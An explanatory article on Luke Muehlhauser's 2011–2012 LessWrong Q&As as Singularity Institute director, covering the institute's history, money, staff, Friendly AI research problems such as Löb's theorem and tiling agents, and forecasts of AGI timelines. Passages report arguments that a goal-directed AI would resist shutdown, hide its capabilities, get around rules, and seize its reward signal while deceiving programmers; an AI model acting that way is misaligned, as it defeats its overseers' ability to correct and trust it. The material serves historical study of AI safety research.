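# Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 LessWrong Q&A as executive director of the Singularity Institute

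## What were these posts, and what was the Singularity Institute in 2011?

In two posts, Luke Muehlhauser answered questions about the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He became its executive director in November 2011. The questions came from readers of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk that the institute had founded. Muehlhauser answered nine of them in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) and four more, in writing, in *Q&A #2 with Luke Muehlhauser, Machine Intelligence Research Institute Executive Director* (2012). The second title uses a name the institute did not adopt until 30 January 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has since put the new name into some of its older web pages.

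Muehlhauser, the new director, thought the institute had done a poor job of telling supporters about its progress. In MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), the first of a planned monthly series, he counted the two Q&As among his first attempts to fix this.

### The institute and its purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At first they meant to build AI themselves, and until 2006 the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised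 between 2000 and 2003 that matching such a machine to human values would be a problem in its own right. This shift seems to have come early in that period, judging by the title of the institute's 2001 publication *Creating Friendly AI*. By August 2011, the mission in the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) was "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

Two ideas lie behind that sentence. The first is the intelligence explosion, which Michael Vassar, the institute's president, set out in the letter that opens the plan. Machines overtake people in new fields every year, and AI design might become one of those fields. A machine better at AI design than its makers could improve its own intelligence, then use the gain to improve it again, and might quickly become an agent vastly more intelligent than any person. This hypothesis was hard to study. Muehlhauser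 called the subject "very uncertain" in his video and pointed out that nobody can run an intelligence explosion as an experiment.

The other idea is Friendly AI, the institute's term for a smarter-than-human machine that benefits people. Muehlhauser explained it to Michael Anissimov, who handled the institute's media work, in *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser* (2011). Suppose that programmers tell a very powerful AI to maximise pleasure. It might turn most of the Earth's resources into computing machinery, killing everyone, and then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat the single most pleasurable experience possible. The AI would be doing what the programmers asked, so it would not stop just because they had meant something else.

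Anissimov asked whether people could control the machine with rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, or switch it off. Muehlhauser thought that an AI with different aims from ours would sooner or later find a way around any rule, because it would be so much cleverer than the people who wrote it. He also said that a machine with goals has a reason to avoid being switched off, and so a reason to hide how capable and dangerous it is. Even if one team did switch off its AI, he said, others would be only months or years behind. The institute therefore wanted an AI whose own goals were good from the start. The case against rules and off-switches is strongest if something like an intelligence explosion happens, because a machine only slightly cleverer than its makers could not count on outwitting them.

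### Staff, activities and money

Yudkowsky was the institute's best-known thinker and a research fellow by title, but in 2011 he spent much of his time on human reasoning. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell visited early that year and recorded in his notes of the conversation that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences, his long series of online essays on rationality, into two books. Yudkowsky was also writing a popular Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality. The institute planned for him to finish the books and then go back to Friendly AI.

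The institute did three kinds of work. It listed research first, which meant mostly papers and essays in mathematics and philosophy, and no AI software. A visiting fellows programme, begun in 2009, brought in students and other promising people for a few months at a time. The second kind of work was rationality training. LessWrong had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in over twenty places, and in 2011 the institute also ran a one-week Rationality Minicamp and a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp. It reasoned that people who thought more clearly would be more likely to understand the AI problem and help with it. The staff knew that outsiders found the combination confusing, and they were already planning a separate organisation for the training.

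The third was the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. According to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's LessWrong post reviewing the institute's tax filings, the institute started the Summit in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Entry was free until 2008. Louie Helm (2011) reported in the institute's year-end appeal that more than 900 people attended the 2011 Summit in New York, where the speakers included Kurzweil, the economist Tyler Cowen and the physicist Max Tegmark.

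The institute spent between half a million and a million dollars a year. Staff told Karnofsky the figure was around $500,000, which he published as a rough estimate. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give firmer and higher figures, with expenses of $644,669 in 2010 and $955,744 in 2011. Donors supplied about 70 per cent of the 2011 revenue of $946,356. Salaries were modest. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Vassar $60,000, by Karnofsky's notes, while Anna Salamon, another research fellow, earned $36,000. In December 2011, *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* put the institute's annual payroll at about $350,000 and its bank balance at roughly $500,000.

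### The Strategic Plan

Muehlhauser's answers lean repeatedly on the Strategic Plan, the institute's first, which he had led the writing of as an intern and which the board had ratified. It has three core strategies:

1. Solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and in other fields relevant to the mission. This included stating the problems clearly, looking for researchers at universities and mathematics competitions, and estimating how large the risk from AI currently was.
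2. Mobilise people, money and other resources. The Summit, LessWrong, Yudkowsky's books, volunteers, press coverage and relations with donors all came under this heading.
3. Improve the organisation itself. The institute intended to publish audited accounts and formal policies, grow to five independent board members, and give every employee a job description and goals with dates. The separate body for rationality training also belonged here.

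The second of the plan's three lists is by far the longest. Although the organisation's first aim was to solve research problems, much of the plan's detail concerned finding the people and money to do so, as did much of the detail in Muehlhauser's answers a few months later.

### From visiting fellow to executive director

Muehlhauser had no background in running a research institute. He studied psychology at university but found he learned faster on his own. He had grown up an enthusiastic evangelical Christian, lost his faith, and become interested in how he could have been so confident and so wrong. He wrote a blog and hosted a podcast of interviews with philosophers and scientists. The institute noticed him when he quickly gained more than 10,000 points of "karma", the score LessWrong users give one another by voting.

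Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles and assumed he "wasn't special enough" to apply even for an unpaid fellowship. Louie Helm, a former visiting fellow, talked him into applying over Skype. Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011. Over the next few months he organised and taught the Minicamp with Salamon, wrote dozens of articles for LessWrong and led the work on the plan. The board hired him as a research fellow on 1 September, and two months later he was executive director. By his own count, this was within nine months of first contacting the institute.

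Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. The board hired Helm as director of development on the same day it hired Muehlhauser. Carl Shulman, who had already written several papers for the institute as a volunteer, joined as a researcher at about that time. Vassar left to start a company in personalised medicine. He kept the title of president but gave up his salary, which Muehlhauser described as Vassar's own idea. The institute had eight full-time staff in September and seven in December, presumably because Vassar had left.

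A reader called wedrifid asked whether this instability was "something to be concerned about". Muehlhauser went through the changes one by one and said he was excited about how the organisation was taking shape, but was more worried about a shortage of people. He said the research team "took a hit" when he left it, and he gave out his email address to anyone who could help write papers. His answer was candid but incomplete. Each departure had an innocent explanation, and the new employees had all proved themselves as volunteers first. Still, the president who had signed the plan in August no longer worked there full-time, and Murray, who had been the main person speaking for the institute when Karnofsky visited, had left altogether. A donor who had assessed the institute in the spring would have needed to reassess it by the winter.

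JoshuaZ, another reader, asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had recently been "just an intern". "Not really," Muehlhauser replied. He thought any problem would be the speed of his promotion, which he saw as a virtue. At the institute you didn't have to "pay your dues", and its leaders would put anyone hard-working, competent and committed wherever they could do the most good. This is slightly at odds with what he had told Anissimov in September, that the institute hired only people who had already done quite a bit of volunteer work, though that was a requirement for work rather than years of service.

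Anissimov had already replied to JoshuaZ in the comments under *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011), the post in which Muehlhauser called for questions. He too praised a meritocratic structure in which newcomers could rise quickly. But he weakened that argument by adding that there were so few dedicated and productive people that joining them gave a person considerable influence. This second point seems more informative, because it means Muehlhauser had few rivals, though he may well have been the best candidate.

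### How the two rounds worked

Muehlhauser posted the call for questions within hours of his appointment, at 04:58 UTC on 7 November 2011, which was still the evening of the 6th in California. He allowed one question per comment, so that people could vote on each question separately, and asked them to keep each one to a paragraph. The thread would stay open for seven days. He said he would "generally answer the top-voted questions" but skip some, and would favour questions about the institute as an organisation over technical details of research.

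Muehlhauser's Q&A was modeled on one that Yudkowsky had held two years earlier. For *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, readers posted dozens of questions in November 2009 and ranked them by voting. Yudkowsky, too, skipped some questions. He filmed his replies on 11 December, and they went online as thirty separate videos.

Some readers didn't want a repeat of the earlier session. One called it "the most horribly designed thing I've ever seen anyone do on LessWrong", because people had to click on each clip in turn and go to another page to see the question. Others asked for text because they had slow connections, read English better than they heard it, or were hard of hearing. One reader who liked video volunteered to type out all two hours of Yudkowsky's answers, and a transcript appeared on 14 November 2011, a week after Muehlhauser's call.

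Muehlhauser kept to video but printed a full transcript beneath it when he posted his answers on 10 December, under the username lukeprog. On 13 December he called for a second round under the same rules and invited readers to repeat anything he had passed over. He answered that round on 6 January 2012, in text only. These are the questions he took, in order:

| Round | Reader | Question |
|---|---|---|
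| Video, December 2011 | wedrifid | Are the staff changes a sign of instability? |
| | JoshuaZ | Does it look bad to promote a recent intern? |
| | quartz | What will you do about the institute's lack of rigour? |
| | XiXiDu | What would you ask a mathematician as good as Terence Tao to work on? |
| | XiXiDu | What would you do with $10 million or $100 million? |
| | JoshuaZ | Should the institute work on rationality as well as AI? |
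| | JoshuaZ | What would make you rethink the institute's goals? |
| | XiXiDu | Will you do experimental AI research? |
| | Wei_Dai | Will you study ways to a good outcome other than building Friendly AI? |
| Text, January 2012 | Bugmaster | What does the institute actually do? |
| | XiXiDu | What if human-level AI were at most ten years away? |
| | MileyCyrus | What budget would it take to solve Friendly AI? |
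| | Wix | How far do staff differ on when the Singularity will happen? |

Two readers, XiXiDu and JoshuaZ, asked six of the nine questions in the video. Muehlhauser responded to some others in the comments, including one about his reading habits, which he thought had little to do with the institute. Another commenter congratulated him and asked why he thought his comparative advantage lay in being an executive director, since the job would cut into his time for reading, writing and thinking. He did not answer that question in the video.

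## What research did Muehlhauser want done, and what became of it?

In the highest-scoring question of the November thread, XiXiDu asked what the institute would tell someone as capable as the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao to do if they offered to work on Friendly AI full-time and for free. Muehlhauser replied by reading out five problems from his September interview with Anissimov. He wanted to publish full technical explanations of them, but the institute was short of researchers and money, so he meanwhile pointed viewers to a talk Yudkowsky had given at the 2011 Summit.

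A mathematician who took up the offer in December 2011 would therefore have received a list of topics, and much of the early work would have been defining the questions precisely. In *So You Want to Save the World*, an outline of open problems written at about the same time, Muehlhauser warned that many of the problems had no precise mathematical statement yet and that all of them were probably "stated poorly".

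### The five problems

Muehlhauser said in the interview that Friendly AI needed a "reflective" decision theory, one that covers how an agent can make the best decisions when it can edit its own source code, including the code that makes the decisions. Ordinary decision theory treats the decision-maker as fixed and compares the actions open to it. An AI that can redesign itself can also become a different decision-maker, so it needs some way to check that the new version will still pursue the old goals.

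The next problem was how to keep an AI's goals consistent when its picture of the world changes. A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and it has to describe those outcomes in some vocabulary. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a later MIRI research agenda, used the example of a system scored on the amount of diamond in its surroundings, with diamond defined as a certain structure of atoms. If the system starts modeling the world in terms of quantum physics, it may be unclear which parts of the new model count as atoms, and so what the goal refers to.

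Muehlhauser also wanted an AI with preferences about the external world instead of about a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns only to maximise a number that its designers send it when it does well, although they care about the work itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a very capable agent would probably seize control of the signal, and that punishing it for trying would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it could succeed. In 2011, the researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an early alternative, the "value learner", which would start out uncertain about its utility function and learn it from evidence. Muehlhauser called this only a first step.

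The fourth problem concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s. Suppose an agent has observed a string of bits, x. It considers every program that a general-purpose computer could run, keeps those whose output begins with x, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

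Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. To predict whether the next bit will be 1, the agent divides M(x1), the total for x followed by a 1, by M(x). A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000, so the agent strongly favours simple explanations until the evidence rules them out.

Every hypothesis in this sum is a computer program, so the agent can't consider a world that no program could simulate. Muehlhauser hoped that a version using higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and relations as well as individual things, could represent stranger possibilities, such as time machines. He also wanted the method to handle observation selection effects, distortions that arise because observers only see evidence compatible with their own existence. For example, people can never observe their own extinction, so their survival so far is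 weaker evidence about the risk than it seems.

Finally, he asked how to approximate these ideals on a real computer. Nobody can calculate the sum above exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever print a given string. Much simpler forms of probabilistic reasoning are hard too. In his outline, Muehlhauser cited proofs that both exact and approximate inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another, are NP-hard. This means no known method is fast in every case. Practitioners use random sampling and other shortcuts.

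In his list, Muehlhauser assumed that people would build advanced AI from explicit parts they could inspect, such as a utility function and a decision rule. He told Anissimov that a safe AI would probably have to use decision theory, not "a relatively opaque neural nets mechanism". That assumption now looks wrong, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. The worry about reward signals applies to them most easily, since their developers train them partly with rewards. It is much less clear how a theory of explicit utility functions applies to them, since they may not have such functions.

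### Why an agent can't easily trust its successor

Work on the self-editing problem produced the most concrete mathematics. Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, explained this work in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, a guide to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff. An agent "tiles" if it can build a slightly better version of itself, which can build another, and so on.

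A hypothetical parent agent is deciding whether to build a successor. Both reason in the same formal theory, T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The parent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor worth building will think of things the parent hasn't. The parent therefore has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, that anything T proves is true, and that the action will therefore be safe.

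The trouble is the claim that anything T proves is true. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent needs to be able to prove □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ is true", without having seen the proof. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only for statements φ that it can already prove outright. His argument uses a sentence L, built so that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ":

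1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. A proof of L would give a proof of □L → φ, because that is what L means. It would also give a proof of □L, because T can verify its own proofs. Together these would give a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □L → φ.
4. This is just L again, so T has proved L.
5. T can therefore prove □L, and step 3 then gives φ.

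The argument works for any statement φ. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove every statement, including that every action is safe, and its proofs would be useless. The parent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though the successor is just as reliable.

A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. But Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist and one of the institute's research associates, explained in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that every agent in the chain must then be able to prove strictly less than the one before. An AI that improved itself this way would lose mathematical ability with each generation. The chain would also have to end, because even a parent that starts with infinitely many stronger theories can step down through them only a finite number of times.

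Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle. In one, the theory includes an unknown number k, and when the successor proves an action safe for k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1. People outside the system can see that k can be as large as they like, but Soares thought it unclear what k would mean to the agent. Another method lets an agent trust a successor whose theory is no weaker than its own, but these theories prove that standard set theory contradicts itself, which one would not want a powerful AI to believe. Soares called these results "technical victories" and did not offer them as designs for a real agent.

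Other people kept trying. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver replaced truth with a weaker notion of what an agent may assert. He also considered forbidding the new agent to act, so that it would serve only as an assistant that proves theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) described a logic of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem can't be derived, because the logic drops some of the conditions the theorem needs. The logic is meant for more humanlike agents, which have imperfect information about the world.

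How much the obstacle matters depends on how AI improves. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with more recent work on tiling agents, thought the obstacle was important for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter was more excited about research that assumes part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, because safety might then be easier to prove.

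### Experiments, proofs and other routes

XiXiDu also asked whether the institute would do experimental AI research. Muehlhauser said that experiments would for now be "a diversion" from more urgent problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. If experiments became more important and the institute had the money, it would run some or pay someone else to. He had told Anissimov that when programmers offered to help, the institute replied that it needed mathematicians.

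Soares and Fallenstein later argued more fully for putting theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows inevitably from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search the tree of possible moves and work backwards from the results. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence. They conceded that in many fields the application had come before the theory, but argued that this was too dangerous when a mistake could kill people.

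Not everyone the institute consulted agreed with its strategy. MIRI (2014) published the transcript of an October 2013 conversation in which Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended it to Karnofsky, to the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", quite unlike anything designed for safety from the start. Steinhardt thought that with more technical work, researchers could add safety later, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei pointed out that nobody could see exactly what a modern perceptual system was doing inside, but he doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous.

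Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He was happy to put a well-understood learning algorithm inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only supplied information. He was much more nervous about anything that chose actions, especially how the AI would modify itself. This distinction seems more useful than the one between theory and experiment, though it still assumes that designers can separate the two kinds of component.

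In the comments to *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor with a background in cryptography, worried instead that even a well-funded team of world-class researchers might do more harm than good by trying to build a Friendly AI. Shulman replied that a good team would hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe, so if it failed, the likely result would be no AI rather than a dangerous one.

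Dai feared a case that this didn't cover: the team might prove a design safe, then discover that the proof contained a mistake or that its formal definition of "safety" had left something out. He said this happened often in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to prove systems secure. Another reader, John Maxwell, objected that proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail much less often. Dai replied that this was because people can test an algorithm, which weeds out many false claims before anyone tries to prove them, and because a correct algorithm is easier to define than a secure system. He expected Friendliness to be even harder than security on both counts. Shulman agreed.

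This is a strong objection to relying on proof, and a solution to the Löb problem would not answer it. Even if a parent agent could fully trust its successor's proofs, they would establish safety only as its programmers had defined it. By October 2013 Muehlhauser described proof as one safeguard among several. He compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties of the system, test others statistically and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that Mars was an unusually simple environment, and Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work.

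Muehlhauser did answer one question from Dai in the video, about whether the institute would study ways to reach a good outcome other than building Friendly AI. He said yes, because nobody knew which strategies were feasible. The institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had already worked on subjects such as differential technological development, which means trying to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Most of this work was unpublished, as was much of the material for the 30 to 40 papers that he said needed someone to write them.

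His outline listed some of the alternatives, including an "Oracle AI" that people would confine and use only to answer questions. He had also discussed whole brain emulation (copying a human mind into a computer) with Anissimov. The institute was interested in it but gave priority to AI, partly because researchers could make progress on Friendly AI straight away, without the vast computing power that emulation research would require.

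### If AGI were ten years away

In the second round, XiXiDu asked what the institute would do if it became clear that AGI was at most ten years away. Muehlhauser said this would be a serious problem, because AGI would by default be extremely destructive and nobody knew how to prevent that. He said the institute's response would depend on who else believed AGI was that close.

Muehlhauser thought that if the belief were widespread, people and money for Friendly AI would be easier to find, and the institute should greatly intensify its efforts. But hundreds of well-funded AGI programmes might also start, and a Friendly AI project would struggle to finish before them. The institute could then develop safety knowledge that worked, though less well, on systems not designed to be Friendly, and spread it widely in the hope that some project would succeed. He thought this would be "a much hairier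 situation" than the one in 2012.

If the evidence were private but convincing, the institute might not publicise it. It would instead ask individual supporters for much more money for Friendly AI theory, hoping not to spur dozens of rival teams to work faster. This is a reasonable way to avoid a race, but by describing it in public, Muehlhauser gave readers a reason to wonder whether the institute would tell them if its forecast timelines became much shorter.

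Since then, the situation has come to look much more like the public case. Yudkowsky said in the October 2013 conversation that he had never had much hope for the fallback plan of handing results to "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world and making its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have taken safety seriously from the start.

The institute's staff did not in fact expect AGI within ten years. Wix had asked how far they differed on the date of the Singularity, and Muehlhauser put a more precise question to them, taken from a survey that FHI had run in 2011. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, by what year would they give a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence? Five of them answered, without their names:

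| Respondent | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI survey, median (excluding five outliers) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Staff member A | 2025 | 2073 | 2168 |
| Staff member B | 2030 | 2060 | 2200 |
| Staff member C | 2027 | 2055 | 2160 |
| Staff member D | 2025 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Staff member E | 2040 | 2080 | 2200 |

The median staff estimate for a 50 per cent chance was 2060, ten years later than the survey's. On this evidence, people who devoted their careers to the dangers of AI didn't think it was closer than others did. The staff's dates for a 50 per cent chance spanned 35 years. Two of their five dates for a 10 per cent chance have now passed, and a third is 2027. Forecasters in 2026 still differ by decades, although some now expect AI to match the best human experts within a few years, well before any of the staff's dates for a 50 per cent chance.

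### From a list of problems to a research programme

Muehlhauser mainly planned to write up the five problems in a technical document called *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which he had proposed soon after he arrived as an intern in April 2011. In the comments under his video, he said it was the only one of his current papers that might count as significant research progress. He meant the others to summarise the basics, which he thought nobody had yet done clearly.

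In his 2012 *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser suggested that Yudkowsky spend a month writing a series of LessWrong posts, which about ten researchers would then turn into an academic document. He estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors. The topics now included economic models of self-improving systems and a version of Solomonoff induction for an agent that is itself part of the world it is predicting. The document was not produced as planned. In October 2013, two and a half years after the original 2011 proposal, Yudkowsky still listed describing the open problems as something he needed to do "as quickly as possible", perhaps starting on Facebook.

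A small workshop in Berkeley made more progress. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, the computer scientist Paul Christiano and the mathematician Mihály Barasz worked there on a single problem from 11 to 17 November 2012. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the main aim was to learn what team size worked best and whether such problems were tractable, and there was only a small chance of a significant result. The participants thought they had got one anyway, worth between one and three papers.

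The result concerned a close relative of Löb's theorem, Alfred Tarski's proof that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Researchers at the workshop found what MIRI called a "loophole", a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. With this logic, a system that can't define truth for its own sentences with certainty might still come very close. But as Soares noted a year later, nobody yet knew how to build an agent that reasoned this way.

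Muehlhauser used the same newsletter to announce that, after twelve years devoted largely to movement-building, the institute would "pivot to research". It had just sold the Summit and handed rationality training to a separate organisation. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, published that April, MIRI (2013) chose what kind of research it would be. It distinguished three:

- Expository research explained existing ideas. MIRI valued it, but thought that more would add little when Bostrom was finishing a book on superintelligence and others were preparing a survey of proposals for handling AI risk.
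- Strategic research studied how AI might develop and what people could do about it. Few people could do this well, and newcomers had trouble catching up because so little was in writing.
- Friendly AI research included philosophical problems too confusing to state crisply, such as how to extrapolate human values, and mathematical ones such as the Löbian obstacle. MIRI chose the mathematics and hoped that the philosophical problems would in time become mathematical too.

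People could also work on the mathematics without sharing MIRI's views. A paper on AI strategy rested on assumptions that many academics rejected, whereas a mathematician could take an interest in a clearly stated problem for its own sake. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of a recent result within hours of MIRI posting it. Workshops also cost only about $5,000 each, so MIRI preferred them to hiring until it knew more about what worked.

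This was a partial retreat from Muehlhauser's answer to Dai. He had said that the institute planned to do more strategic work, but 16 months later it planned to spend only a minority of its research budget on such work, although Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on it. Muehlhauser's reasons for the change differed slightly from Yudkowsky's. He told Karnofsky and the others that some strategic questions could only be answered by trying to build the systems, and that technical problems attracted cleverer people, whom he could then interest in strategy. He had already invited workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book.

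Soares and Fallenstein kept the problems of 2011 in the agenda they wrote in 2014. They treated the trust problem as part of "Vingean reflection", the study of how to reason about agents smarter than oneself. They turned changing world models and the limits of Solomonoff induction into separate formal research problems. They also gave more prominence to a problem missing from Muehlhauser's five, which was how to design an AI that lets its programmers correct their mistakes. The mathematician XiXiDu imagined would have found this agenda much more useful than the list in the video.

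MIRI eventually lost confidence that its own technical research would be enough. In December 2020 it announced that a separate, mostly unpublished line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work because it thought research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time.

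## How could outsiders tell whether the institute's work was any good?

In the November thread, a reader named quartz asked Muehlhauser how he would address the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", a question he answered on video. Quartz wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had said at the 2011 Summit that building Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, quartz argued, AI and machine learning researchers should be able to recognise good work by the institute. They evidently didn't, and most of its publications were high-level arguments.

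Another reader asked which research anyone had seen in enough detail to call high-quality. James Miller, who taught game theory, replied that he had read most of Yudkowsky's work for a book on the Singularity and had an extremely high opinion of it and of Shulman's papers. Shulman listed other academics who had found the institute useful. The philosopher David Chalmers had called its work on decision theory a major advance, though he was frustrated that it hadn't done more to explain the work to other philosophers. A philosophy dissertation named Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as one of three inspirations, alongside books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Shulman conceded that academics like these were a minority and that the institute had no one with a PhD on staff.

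This is modest evidence, because Shulman worked for the institute and, according to the institute, Chalmers and Miller had both spoken at its Summit. Neither Chalmers nor Miller was a machine learning researcher, so their praise didn't meet quartz's test.

### Should the institute publish in journals?

Muehlhauser at first took quartz to be complaining about a lack of journal articles, and said he was well placed to answer because he used to make the same complaint. In March 2011, before he became an intern at the institute, he had written *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, pointing out that after ten years the institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. He thought such articles would impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult and save its staff from repeatedly answering the same basic questions. They would also help clever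 outsiders contribute, and invite criticism, some of it useful.

To show what journals would demand, Muehlhauser went through Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, about working out what people would want an AI to do. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He uses "extrapolation" for working out that this person, in a sense, wants box B, but also for working out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Muehlhauser objected that philosophers keep the two apart for good reasons, since the first corrects a mistake about how to get the diamond, whereas the second may change what the person ultimately wants. This seems a better argument for journals than the points about reputation, because the confusion was in the ideas and a good reviewer might have caught it.

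By 10 April, Muehlhauser had posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. It was only a few lines long, and when a reader asked for a fuller argument, he said he probably wouldn't take the time. In the video, Muehlhauser gave four reasons:

- More people read Yudkowsky's blog posts, or the drafts on Bostrom's website, than read the journals.
- Most of a writer's time often goes on "tweaking" an article after a journal has accepted it.
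- Reviewers are biased and dislike ideas that sound weird.
- Publication takes between four months and two years.

Muehlhauser said that academics have to put up with the effort and delay of journal publishing to get tenure, but the institute was trying to solve hard problems quickly. He still wanted it to publish more, mostly as blog posts and working papers, and in journals when the extra effort and delay were small.

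Readers had already challenged parts of this in April. One said that reviewers send detailed criticisms before a journal accepts a paper, and that the paper has often become really good by the time it appears. On this account, much of the revision time goes into fixing arguments rather than polishing sentences. The same reader said that peer review keeps authors honest about rival theories and earlier research. Experts could check these things themselves, but most of the institute's donors were not experts and needed some sign that somebody had checked.

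Another reader brought up Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous math problem, and simply posted his work online. Others replied that versions of the proof had since been refereed, and that very few unpublished papers are like Perelman's.

Muehlhauser's example was the Polymath Project, which he described by reading from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. In January 2009 Gowers posted an important unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Nobody did for seven hours, until the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi suggested an easier variation. Within twenty minutes a high-school teacher and Terence Tao joined in. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem that included the original as a special case. Muehlhauser said the institute had "already done this", though not quite as fast.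 Yudkowsky had posted open problems in decision theory, readers had proposed solutions, and a workshop and an active mailing list had followed.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Polymath's participants agreed on what would count as a solution, and several of them were among the people best able to recognise one. The institute was still trying to define its problems in decision theory. When Muehlhauser later said in the November thread that the field offered results most people could agree on, another reader called the results so far "so tenuous" that they mainly helped to clarify the questions. Fast, open collaboration can work without journals if enough experts take part. The institute had few experts, so it needed outside reviewers more than Gowers did.

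### What there was to see

The most popular reply to the video came from a reader called bryjnar, who had voted for quartz's question and felt that Muehlhauser had missed its point. If the institute's main concern was solving important technical problems, bryjnar asked, "where is the progress?" Yudkowsky's draft paper on decision theory was a step in the right direction, but bryjnar wanted much more like it and regarded the Sequences as thoughtful blog posts, not a polished series of arguments. Journals would provide useful discipline, bryjnar thought, but even a public draft would let outsiders assess the work.

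Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more." He said he talked "almost non-stop" with his colleagues about the need to publish, and thought the shortage of published research might be the real reason many people rejected the institute. When bryjnar summed up his answer as "Publishing research would help, and we're working on it", he wrote back, "Correct!" The reasons against journals therefore didn't resolve the problem, because both men wanted more written work that people could read and the institute hadn't produced it.

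A month later, Bugmaster asked what the institute actually did, and Muehlhauser made a similar admission, calling the issue "my own biggest concern right now". He said donors wanted a visible return on their money, but the researchers hadn't written up much of their work, Yudkowsky's books weren't out, and Shulman was spending a lot of time behind the scenes with people interested in effective charity. Supporters saw the Summit, a few papers a year, some web pages and posts, and a couple of training camps. "That's good, but not good enough!" he wrote, and he promised to favour projects that people could see, including more publications in 2012.

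By his account in the video, the thinking behind the 30 to 40 unwritten papers was already done. MIRI's list of its publications, which files most items under the year they first appeared, gives a fair idea of what came out:

| Year | Total | Journal articles | Book chapters and conference papers | Drafts, reports and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
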